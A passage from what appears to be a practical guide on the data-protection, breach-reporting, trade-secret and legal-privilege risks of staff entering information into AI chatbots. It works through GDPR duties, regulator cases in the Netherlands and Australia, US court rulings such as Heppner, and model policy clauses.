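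| 44 to 49 | Have a lawful route for data that leaves the EU | Where each tool processes data, and under which route |

**Purpose, amount and time.** The guest wrote to get her complaint dealt with, and a summary for the regional director serves that purpose. Having a chatbot invent typical customers from a year of complaints for an advertising campaign probably doesn't. The director doesn't need her booking number, so the manager should leave it out. The limit on how long the data may be kept applies to every copy, including the provider's.

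Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate, which matters as much for outputs as for inputs. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's brochure on AI and the GDPR, *Informatiebrochure over artificiële intelligentiesystemen en de AVG*, lists accuracy among the principles and adds that human oversight is crucial, especially for high-risk systems. The employer must also be able to prove that it follows the principles. The approved list can provide much of that proof if it records the purpose and legal basis next to each tool.

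Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Companies mostly rely on a contract with the person, a legal obligation or their own legitimate interests. Consent rarely works for staff, because employees can hardly refuse their employer freely, or for customers who never expected their data to go into a chatbot.

An employer that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's national regulators, set out in an opinion on AI models (EDPB, 2025). First, the interest must be lawful, precisely described and real. Second, the employer must need the data to pursue that interest. Third, the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Clearing a backlog of three hundred complaints would pass the first step, whereas "we might find AI useful" would not. The hotel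 could also argue that it needs the tool to clear the backlog, but the second step is much harder to pass for a single letter that the manager can read in two minutes. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

**Special data.** Article 9 bans the use of data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and a few other subjects, unless one of its exceptions applies. The hotel could point to the exception for legal claims if the guest is seeking compensation. A clinic can use the exception for medical care under professional secrecy. Without an exception, even a strong legitimate interest does not permit the use. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that the ban also covers sensitive facts that somebody can deduce from ordinary ones, so an AI tool that uses absence dates to infer which employees may be ill is probably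 producing special data.

**Telling people.** Under Articles 13 and 14, an employer has to tell people, among other things, who receives their data, how long it keeps the data and whether the data leaves the EU. The hotel doesn't have to write to each guest whenever a manager uses a chatbot, but its privacy notice should list AI providers among the recipients. It must also tell people before using their data for a new purpose. Staff need a notice too, because their chats are personal data about them.

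People can also ask for a copy of their data under Article 15. If the guest does, the hotel may have to search its saved chats as well as the complaint file. It can't search the manager's personal account. An employer that keeps every chat for years has far more to search.

**Contracts.** Under Article 28, a data processing agreement must require the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, help with requests and breaches, allow audits, and delete or return all the data when the service ends. The processor also needs the controller's permission to use other processors. Most AI providers ask for a general permission and then publish a list of suppliers, to which the customer can object within a set time. Someone at the company has to read the emails that announce changes to that list. Attackers took Notion customers' chats from Fireworks AI, for example,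 so those customers had a reason to know which supplier held their data.

**Security.** Article 32 requires the employer to make sure that people who work for it handle personal data only on its instructions. The staff policy is therefore part of the security the law requires, alongside single sign-on and access controls.

Article 35 requires an employer to carry out an impact assessment before it starts a use that is likely to put people at high risk, such as handling health data on a large scale or automatically deciding who gets a job interview. In the assessment, the employer describes the use, considers whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and how it will address them. An assessment isn't needed for polishing emails, but it almost certainly is for a tool that summarises every patient letter in a hospital.

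Data that leaves the EU needs one of the routes in Articles 44 to 49. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission accepts another country's protection as good enough. The 2023 decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so the approver should check that the provider is on the list and that the decision is still in force. Other transfers usually use standard contract clauses, which also require the employer to assess the law of the receiving country. The exceptions in Article 49, such as explicit consent, suit occasional transfers but not a tool that staff use every day.

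Even when data is stored in Europe, access by support staff in another country counts as a transfer. Staff who use a personal account can bypass all of these checks. In February 2025 the Dutch regulator warned users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, that entering information about other people could break privacy law (DutchNews.nl, *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek*, 2025). The regulator also questioned whether Chinese companies met the strict conditions for taking Europeans' data abroad (Security Management, *Privacywaakhond AP waarschuwt voor chatbot DeepSeek*).

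### A patient letter in a personal account

Suppose a clinic receptionist pastes a specialist's letter into her own ChatGPT account on a Tuesday to get a version the patient can understand. The clinic's rules forbid this. At ten on Friday morning she mentions it to the practice manager, who looks at the chat on the receptionist's phone and is sure by noon what happened.

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure. Sending the letter to OpenAI is very likely a breach, even though nobody broke into anything and perhaps nobody there will ever read it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024), a warning from the Dutch data-protection regulator, treats it as a data leak when an employee enters personal data into a chatbot against the employer's rules. The regulator had received several reports of such leaks, including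 one from a general practice where an employee had entered patients' medical data and one from a telecoms company where an employee had entered a file with customers' addresses.

If the clinic's policy had allowed the receptionist to enter patient data into the AI tool, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would not call it a data breach, but it adds that such use is often unlawful. Permitting everything would therefore leave patients no better off and put the clinic in continuing infringement of the rules on legal basis, health data and contracts.

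Under Article 33, the clinic has to report the breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. In their guidance, European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. On that reading, the 72 hours start no later than noon on Friday, so the clinic should plan to report by noon on Monday, without counting on extra time for the weekend.

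The reporting deadline arguably started running on Tuesday, because the receptionist works for the clinic and knew what she had done. The GDPR doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. She may not have realised it was a breach, which is a good reason to tell staff plainly that it is. If the clinic reports on Friday afternoon, it avoids most of this argument. It can send what it knows and add the rest later, but if it misses the deadline it has to explain why.

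**Who must be told.** The table sets out the thresholds.

| Who | When the clinic must act |
| --- | --- |
| Its own breach register | Always |
| The regulator | Unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| The patient | If the risk to the patient is likely to be high |

KVK's *How to prevent a data breach*, the Dutch Chamber of Commerce's advice to small firms, gives the same 72 hours and also tells them to keep a register. The clinic would find it hard to call the risk unlikely, because a company with no obligations to the clinic now holds a named patient's diagnosis. It is less clear whether the risk to the patient is high. If the receptionist had switched training off and deleted the chat, the clinic could fairly say it was not. But the letter contains health data, the clinic can't check what copies remain, and the Dutch regulator says that telling both the regulator and the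 victims is mandatory in many cases. The clinic will have to speak to the patient about the letter anyway, so it may as well tell them about the breach.

Before anybody deletes the chat, the manager should record what the receptionist pasted and whether her settings allowed the AI provider to use it for training, because nobody can assess a breach without knowing what data it involved. The receptionist should then delete the chat herself.

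If she had used the clinic's business account instead, breaking a rule against entering health data there, the letter would have gone to a processor bound to secrecy. The clinic would still have to record and assess the mistake, but the risk would be much smaller, and the clinic might well not have to notify anyone.

When the leak happens at the provider, the provider must tell the employer without undue delay, and the employer's 72 hours generally run from that message. A European company with chats in the Notion theft would count from Notion's warning on 9 November 2026, although the attack was on 24 October. Meeting the deadline therefore depends on someone reading the inbox that Notion wrote to.

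### What regulators have found so far

The Dutch regulator received 39,407 breach reports in 2025, according to Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026), and counted 1,742 account takeovers, up from 607 the year before. It did not say how many of the reports involved chatbots, so the total is weak evidence of how often chatbot use leads to a breach, but it does show that reporting is routine in the Netherlands. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, a law firm's comment on the regulator's 2024 warning, advises employers to include chatbot examples in their breach policy and training, and notes that the regulator can fine those who fail to report.

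In a more recent Dutch case, the city of Eindhoven reported a breach after employees uploaded files containing personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes the breach to ignorance and convenience, not ill will. Its scope was unclear, which is typical when staff use personal accounts and public tools, because the employer has no log to consult.

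**Victoria.** The most detailed ruling on an employee's use of a chatbot comes from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which Corrs' *GenAI in the workplace* describes as the first Australian privacy regulator to make findings on the subject. The case concerned a child-protection worker who used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the worker had entered names and risk assessments. The report listed a doll connected with the allegations against the father among the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided, which understated the danger to the child.

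A legal officer noticed the report's odd analysis about a week after the department had submitted it. The errors did not change the outcome for the child. The department reported the incident in December 2023, and OVIC found serious breaches of two of the state's privacy principles, which cover taking reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and protecting it from unauthorised disclosure. Articles 5 and 32 of the GDPR are close equivalents.

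The department had argued that its acceptable-use policy for technology and its online courses on privacy, security and human rights already served as controls. OVIC called these far from sufficient, because general material could not teach staff how to use a new kind of tool. The department had no rules or training on generative AI, and no technical barrier. By the time of the ruling it had issued specific guidance, which OVIC considered broadly fit for purpose. But the department still could not see what staff were entering, and OVIC decided that in child protection the harm could be too great to manage by policy alone.

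It ordered the department to take six steps, the main ones being to:

- forbid child-protection staff to use external AI text tools at work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly;
- scan regularly for similar tools and block those too;
- stop the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The other two steps were to confirm the measures to OVIC and report on how well they worked. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026.

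An internal review of the worker's wider unit found 100 cases in one year with signs that someone may have used ChatGPT on the documents, and nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. These figures don't prove that staff uploaded information, because people can visit the site without doing so and can write stilted sentences without ChatGPT. They do show that the department did not know how widely staff were using the tool, which is what counted against the department. For employers elsewhere, the ruling suggests that a general IT policy is unlikely to count as a reasonable step, and that a regulator may expect them to block access as well as issue rules to protect the data that could do the most harm.

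Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT with more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied to the Resilient Homes Program for help after floods. The spreadsheet contained names, addresses, dates of birth, health information and some comments on people's finances, according to NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The agency's first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, estimated that up to 3,000 people were affected, and the final count was 2,031.

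The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but notifying people took until October. Butcher (2026) explains in *New details emerge on RA data breach* that the upload had gone to a personal account, so the authority depended on the contractor to hand over the file, and the contractor at first supplied the wrong ones. Forensic specialists then had to work out whose details it contained. The responsible minister learned of the breach formally on 7 July and later called the delay unsatisfactory.

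On 10 October 2025, IPC NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025) confirmed that the state's Privacy Commissioner was in contact with the authority. Under the GDPR, the authority would have had to make a first report to the regulator within three days of being reasonably sure that personal data had leaked, long before it had identified everyone affected.

There is no sign that anyone else obtained the data, but a March 2026 entry in the NSW Reconstruction Authority's public register of breaches lists the period of exposure as "Ongoing" because the authority cannot retrieve the copy. An independent review asked for stronger policies, clearer decision-making and more regular security checks. The authority has since added guidance on AI to its privacy plan, blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems.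 The limit on downloads may matter most, since the contractor could not have uploaded the spreadsheet without first exporting it.

Regulators have also turned to the providers in 2026. The findings on OpenAI by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts are a reminder that a provider can break the law with data that the employer had no right to send, though they don't determine what an employer's staff may enter.

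### The United States and Hong Kong

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. An employer there has to work out which sector and state laws apply, and the answer can differ even for the same document.

| Law | Whom it binds | Contract it needs from the provider | Notice after a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Almost any organisation that handles data about people in the EU | Data processing agreement | Regulator within 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely |
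| HIPAA (US) | Healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Business associate agreement | Patients within 60 days |
| California's privacy laws | Mainly larger companies that do business there | Service-provider contract | Residents within 30 days, for listed kinds of data |
| Hong Kong's privacy ordinance | Any employer that controls personal data there | Contract or other means of control | Voluntary, under the regulator's guidance |

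**HIPAA.** The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act is the main American law on health records. An American clinic that pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot needs a business associate agreement with the provider, a contract in which the provider accepts its own duties under the law. Personal accounts don't come with one. An agreement may cover only some features of a product, as Anthropic's does for health data, so a policy that says "Claude is approved for patient data" would be too broad. The approved list should name the covered features.

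The question about the receptionist, which the GDPR leaves open, is settled under HIPAA. The clinic counts as knowing of a breach as soon as any member of staff, other than the person who committed it, knows or should have known of it. A forbidden disclosure is also presumed to be a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the data was compromised.

HIPAA is looser than European law on removing identifiers. A clinic can remove 18 listed kinds, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, and then treat the rest of the record as outside the law unless it knows that the remainder could still identify the patient. European law has no such list, so a letter about a rare illness in a small town might pass the American test and still be personal data in Europe. HIPAA also doesn't cover most employers, so it wouldn't protect an American hotel's file on the guest with the allergy.

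**California.** The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to companies with annual revenue above roughly $26 million, and to some smaller ones that deal in a lot of personal data. Since 2023 it has covered data about staff and job applicants as well as customers. When a company collects people's data, it must tell them how long it will keep each category or how it will decide. Its contract with a provider must prohibit the provider from using the data for unrelated purposes. Without such a contract, the provider is a "third party", which is roughly a provider's position under the GDPR when staff use personal accounts.

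After some thefts of unencrypted data, Californians can sue a company with poor security for a fixed sum per person, without proving a loss. The theft of a spreadsheet like the one in New South Wales could therefore cost a company much more than the theft of a single letter. Since January 2026, a separate state law has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering certain breaches. An employee pasting data into an AI tool may not count as such a breach, because the law applies only when someone acquires the data without authority.

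Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance puts the duties on the employer rather than on the provider. The employer must use contracts or other means to make sure a processor keeps personal data secure and doesn't hold it longer than necessary. The ordinance was written without a duty to report breaches, though the regulator asks employers to report them. It also treats what employees do at work as the employer's act, even if the employer didn't know about it, unless the employer took practicable steps to prevent it. An employer that had adopted and taught rules on the points in the regulator's checklist would have some evidence that it took such steps.

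### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the EU's AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) gives its aim as cutting companies' compliance costs. The package went ahead as two separate proposals, and by December 2026 only the one on AI had become law. Employers can easily misread a headline about "the omnibus" as news about both.

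**The GDPR duties have not changed.** EU member states agreed their negotiating position on proposed changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they must still settle a final text with the European Parliament and the Commission. *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (Diario Sabemos, 2026) reported on 3 November that no right or obligation had yet changed.

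The Commission's draft would give an organisation 96 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and would require a report only if the breach is likely to put people at high risk. The Council also wants longer deadlines and a narrower duty to report. Under these proposals, the clinic would have until noon on Tuesday, and might not have to report at all if it decided that the risk to the patient was not high. Staff should still tell the employer the same day, because the employer can't judge the risk until it knows about the breach.

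White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council decided to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The Council wants new wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports. For now, deleting the guest's name from her letter still isn't enough to take it outside the GDPR.

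A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the package would weaken the position of staff, according to Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*, netzpolitik.org's collection of articles on the plans. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. The institute represents the unions' side, but the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment, so supporters of the package have little evidence to counter the study.

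**The AI Act's staff-literacy duty has changed.** From February 2025, Article 4 required organisations that use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and the changes were in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Employers must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

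The duty is softer, but it still applies to employers of every size whose staff use chatbots. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that it also covers contractors and others who use AI on the employer's behalf. That would have included the contractor in New South Wales. An employer has to take account of what people already know, which tools they use and whom the tools affect, so a clinic should teach its receptionists something different from what a software firm teaches its programmers. It doesn't need certificates, a standard course or an AI officer.

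The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the training, its content and who took part. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a failure of care, especially if someone is harmed. General courses did not help the department in the Victorian ruling, so an hour's training with examples from the employer's own work seems worth the time.

### A model clause on personal data

This clause is for a company that is subject to the GDPR and has a business account and a data processing agreement. Companies elsewhere should replace the 72 hours with their own deadline. Smaller firms without a data protection officer (the person who advises on this law) can name their legal adviser instead.

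> Staff may enter information about identifiable people only into tools that the approved list marks for personal data, and only for the uses shown there. For each use, the list gives the purpose, the legal basis, the provider's role, the place of processing and the legal route for any transfer abroad. Staff must enter no more personal data than the task needs, and must not reuse it for another purpose. They must not enter data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership or sex life unless the AI lead has recorded which legal exception applies. Before the company uses a tool for personal data, the AI lead must sign a data processing agreement, ask the data protection officer whether the use needs an impact assessment, and have the privacy notices updated. Entering personal data into a personal account or an unlisted tool is a data breach, even if nobody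 else appears to have seen it. Anyone who does this, or learns that a colleague has, must tell the AI lead immediately, including at weekends, and must not delete the chat until the AI lead has recorded its contents. The data protection officer must decide whether the company has to notify the regulator and the people affected, record the decision, and send any notice to the regulator within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the breach. Employees and contractors must complete training on these rules, with examples from their own work, before they use an AI tool. The company records who has completed it.

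## Trade secrets, legal privilege and contractual secrecy

Data-protection law does not cover a chip design, a supplier's prices or a legal opinion that names nobody, but pasting one of these into a chatbot can harm the company even if the text never leaks. Trade-secret law protects information only while its owner takes steps to keep it secret, and a client can lose legal privilege over a lawyer's advice by sharing it with an outsider. An employee can also breach a confidentiality agreement by sending text to a recipient the agreement does not allow, even if nobody there reads it.

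### What counts as a trade secret

Under the main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily work it out by proper means. The test in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is very similar. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have easy access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

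Owners don't register trade secrets, and protection can last indefinitely. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe With AI* (2026), a law firm's article, gives the example of the Coca-Cola formula, which has been a trade secret for more than a century. Samsung's code for spotting defective equipment would probably meet the requirement that a trade secret have value, since a rival chip maker could use it. It is less clear that Samsung had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, because it had opened ChatGPT to the whole division and only asked staff to be careful.

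A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection for it. Companies regularly show drawings to contract manufacturers, for example, and keep their protection because the manufacturers promise not to pass the drawings on. With an AI tool, much therefore depends on whether the provider has made a similar promise.

### Trade secrets in a personal account

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) identifies *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, decided in January 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, as the first decision to address this question directly. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, accused OpenAI of taking and selling frameworks for AI systems that she had developed in ChatGPT on a consumer account. The judge dismissed her trade-secret claim because she had given the ideas to a company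 with no duty to keep them secret. Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the output and that she had no real choice but to accept them. The judge rejected both arguments because the test concerns secrecy, not ownership or the fairness of the contract.

The ruling is only a rough guide for employers, because Trinidad had not alleged any measures to protect her ideas and the judge dismissed the case before hearing evidence. An employer's case would usually look different. Suppose an engineer pastes code into a personal account against company rules, and a year later a former colleague takes the same code to a competitor. The competitor will argue that the code was no longer secret. The company can reply that it had forbidden the paste, that it never chose to disclose anything and that its rivals still don't know the code.

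That reply has some support. The National Law Review notes that the standard does not require perfection. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a federal appeals court decision under which confidentiality agreements in employment contracts may be enough on their own, at least at the start of a case. But courts judge the measures as they stood when the secret was taken, so a policy written after the incident doesn't help. An American employer should avoid defining "confidential" so widely that staff can't discuss their pay or working conditions, because that can break labour law.

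Personal accounts cause a further problem when people leave, because the company's administrators cannot close them. In *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, a company sued a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and kept access to the recordings after his dismissal (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

### Trade secrets in a business account

No reported decision in the United States or the EU appears to have settled whether a trade secret loses protection when someone enters it into a business AI account with secrecy terms. Collings (2026), in *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, calls even the law on public tools unstable. Still, there is a strong argument that protection survives. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, make the customer's content confidential, so pasting code into Claude Enterprise resembles sending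 drawings to a contract manufacturer bound to secrecy. Ropes & Gray thinks that business terms lower the risk if they forbid training, restrict human reading, impose secrecy and give the customer rights to delete data and to audit the provider. The firm adds that some risk remains because other companies in the chain may also handle the text.

An employer that relies on this argument may have to prove years later which terms applied on a given day. Providers change their terms often, so the AI lead should save a dated copy of each version.

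A company's own prompts can be trade secrets too. A tested library of prompts that shows how a firm prices its bids is a plausible candidate if the firm restricts access to it, but a one-off question is not.

### Legal privilege and work product

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from opponents, courts and investigators. American federal courts generally ask whether the communication was between a client and a lawyer, whether they meant to keep it confidential and did, and whether its purpose was legal advice.

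The United States also has the work product doctrine, which protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. A client usually loses privilege by showing the communication to any outsider, but the owner of work product generally loses protection only by showing it to the opponent or making it much easier for the opponent to get.

### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. When FBI agents searched his home in November, they seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. His lawyers claimed privilege, arguing that he had entered information he had learned from them and had written the reports to give to them, which he later did.

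Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled from the bench on 10 February and gave written reasons a week later. He rejected the claim of privilege on three grounds:

- **Claude is not a lawyer.** In Judge Rakoff's view this was enough to decide the point.
- **The conversations were not confidential.** Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of 19 February 2025 told users that the company collected their inputs and outputs, used them for training and could disclose data to third parties, including regulators.
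- **Heppner did not use Claude to obtain legal advice.** Rakoff found this closer, because the lawyers said that Heppner had used it in order to talk to them. If they had told him to do so, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, like an expert whom a lawyer brings in. Since he had acted on his own, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it can't give formal legal advice.

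Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. They weren't work product either, because the lawyers had neither asked for them nor shaped their contents. Rakoff added in a footnote that Heppner had waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then typed into Claude.

The second ground is open to question. As of the date of the policy Rakoff cited, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in, with some exceptions, and Rakoff doesn't state in the opinion which setting Heppner used. But Anthropic's right to disclose data to third parties did not depend on that setting. Lawfare accepts the outcome but criticises Rakoff for making a defendant's right to prepare a defence depend on a company's terms of service.

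### The rulings that went the other way

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a judge in Michigan reached a different result. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the demand because it was late and the material wasn't subject to disclosure. He added that the work product doctrine would have protected the material anyway. Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT, he reasoned, because chatbots are "tools, not persons" and she had not given her notes to the company. He did not examine ChatGPT's terms.

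In a law firm's review, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) count four civil rulings on this side and call *Heppner* the only outlier.

| Ruling in 2026 | Who used the chatbot | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Heppner*, federal court in New York, February | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No privilege and no work product |
| *Warner*, federal court in Michigan, February | An employee without a lawyer | Work product |
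| *Morgan*, federal court in Colorado, March | A former manager without a lawyer | Work product, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate*, Texas Business Court, June | A company with lawyers | Work product, except for some pages |
| *Assini*, state court in New York, June | A defendant without a lawyer | Work product; the judge blocked a demand to OpenAI for his whole account |

*Tate* is the case closest to an ordinary employer's position. The judge read the company's ChatGPT conversations in private before ruling, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He ordered the company to hand over the pages that weren't work product and to list every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT.

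All four civil rulings concern work product, so they don't contradict Rakoff on privilege. Patti even cited an earlier decision that voluntarily showing confidential material to a third party waives privilege. The courts do disagree about how much privacy a chatbot user can expect. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) accepted that consumer tools collect data for training but held that this does not remove all privacy. She compared them to Gmail, which also passes private messages through an outside company. Jacklin-Levin (2026) reports in *Watch out for AI's potential impact on legal privilege* that the question has also reached courts in other countries, including South Africa and the United Kingdom.

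### What this means for staff with legal questions

If the hotel in the allergy example is in the United States and its manager asks a chatbot whether the hotel is liable, the answer may be yes, because the guest had warned the staff. On Rakoff's reasoning, that conversation isn't privileged on any kind of account because it isn't with a lawyer, so the guest's lawyers could ask for it. If the guest had already threatened to sue, the hotel could argue that the chat was work product, and the Texas judge would be more likely than Rakoff to accept that argument.

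If the manager instead pastes in an opinion from the hotel's lawyer and asks for a summary, the opinion is already privileged, but sharing it could waive that privilege. If the manager uses a personal account, Rakoff's footnote weighs directly against the hotel. A business account with secrecy terms puts the hotel in a much better position, although the footnote treats sharing with Anthropic like sharing with any other third party, whatever the terms. The counterargument is that companies send privileged emails through outside providers every day.

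No ruling has decided whether privilege applies when a company's lawyers tell staff to use a business account, as the National Law Review also notes. DLA Piper (2026) thinks business tools minimise the risk but may not remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning could reach business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It advises having lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters, which costs little and fits Rakoff's remark about agents. Oversight by an in-house lawyer may not be enough in EU competition investigations, because the EU's Court of Justice does not extend privilege to in-house lawyers there.

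### Lawyers and other professionals

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality is wider than privilege and covers nearly everything they learn while representing a client. Formal Opinion 512, issued by the American Bar Association in July 2024, applies the association's model rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should read a tool's terms, or consult someone who has, and assess who might gain access to what they enter. If the tool learns from its inputs, they need the client's informed consent before entering information about the case, and a standard line in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion doesn't bind anyone directly, since each state sets its own rules, but state bodies have followed with their own guidance.

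Several state bars have cautioned lawyers to use business versions of AI tools with secrecy terms, according to DLA Piper. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* lists New York City Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6 among the ethics opinions that warn of waiver. That opinion covers AI tools that record and summarise conversations with clients, so a law firm should treat a meeting recorder as carefully as a chatbot.

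Doctors, accountants and tax advisers often have similar duties. In Germany, it is a crime for them to disclose a client's or patient's secrets without authorisation. They may use outside service providers where necessary, but they are expected to bind those providers to secrecy, which a personal account with an AI tool does not do.

### Clients' contracts and court orders

Most companies also hold secrets that belong to others. Under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), one party promises to keep the other's information secret, to use it only for a stated purpose, to show it only to certain people and usually to return or destroy it on request. Many NDAs predate chatbots, so whether staff may enter the information into one depends on general words such as "disclose to any third party".

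The *Morgan* case suggests how a judge might read such words. The court had already ordered both sides to keep certain documents confidential, in an order that didn't mention AI. Dominguez Braswell noted that sending the documents to an AI provider that stores them may already have broken it. She then added explicit conditions. Nobody could enter confidential material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

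- forbade storing or using inputs to train or improve the model;
- forbade disclosure to others, except where the service couldn't work without it, and then only on equally strict terms;
- let the user have the material deleted on request.

The user also had to keep written proof of these terms. The judge expected the conditions to rule out most free and low-cost tools. They are a sensible minimum for anyone's confidential information, and the model clause below uses them. Some courts go further. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that the court barred open AI tools for everything the parties exchanged as evidence. Staff who help with a lawsuit therefore need to ask the legal team before pasting anything from the other side into an AI tool.

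**Subcontractors.** Many clients forbid their suppliers to use subcontractors without written consent. A translation agency is clearly a subcontractor, but a consultancy's email host would not normally be called one. An AI provider is more like the email host when a consultant uses Claude to tidy her own notes, and more like the agency when she has Claude write most of the client's market study. Asking the client once and naming the provider in the contract is easier than arguing about it later. The request should also name the provider's own suppliers, since a client that approved Notion may not know that it uses Fireworks.

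Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, **inside information** is precise, unpublished information about a listed company or its securities that would probably move the price significantly. Harmonic's counts suggest that staff paste this kind of information, such as material on mergers, into AI tools.

People who hold inside information may disclose it only in the normal course of their work. If a listed company passes it to an outsider who owes no duty of confidentiality, the company must generally publish it, at once if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it wasn't. Nobody appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot provider counts as such an outsider when no person reads the text. If a finance assistant used a personal chatbot account to polish draft results three days before publication, the company would have to argue the point with its regulator.

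A business account comes with a duty of confidentiality. But the company's own administrators may be able to open the chat, and the company must include on its insider list anyone whose work gives them access to inside information.

### A supplier's price list

Suppose a furniture maker is choosing between two hinge suppliers. Each has sent a price list under an NDA so that the company can evaluate a possible supply contract. A buyer at the company uploads both lists to an AI tool and asks which supplier is cheaper for next year's volumes.

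Comparing prices is part of evaluating a supply contract, so the purpose is probably fine. The trouble is more likely to come from the recipient, which depends on the NDA's wording and on the account:

| Who may see the list under the NDA | Business account | Personal account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees only | Very likely a breach without the supplier's consent | Breach |
| Employees, and service providers bound to equal secrecy | Probably allowed, if the provider's terms match | Breach |
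| No third parties, with no mention of AI or service providers | Unclear, so ask the supplier | Very likely a breach |
| Anyone who needs it, but no AI tools | Breach | Breach |

The supplier's prices may also be a trade secret, because a rival could use them to undercut it. The supplier took reasonable steps to keep them secret by insisting on an NDA, so the buyer's mistake probably doesn't destroy that protection. The supplier could then sue the furniture maker under trade-secret law as well as under the contract. NDAs often don't cap damages, while the AI provider's liability to its customer may be capped at a year's fees. The supplier would still have to show a loss to recover much, which is hard if nobody saw the prices.

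The buyer still has duties after the upload. If the first supplier asks for its list back, the buyer has to delete both the uploaded file and the chat. Sending the comparison table to the second supplier to win a discount would disclose the first supplier's prices, which would be a breach even if the buyer had made the table by hand.

The buyer could avoid most of this by giving the tool invented prices, asking it for a spreadsheet formula, and running that formula on the real lists.

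### A model clause on secrets and legal advice

This clause is written for business accounts. A listed company should add its own rules on inside information, and a law firm or medical practice should add the rules of its profession.

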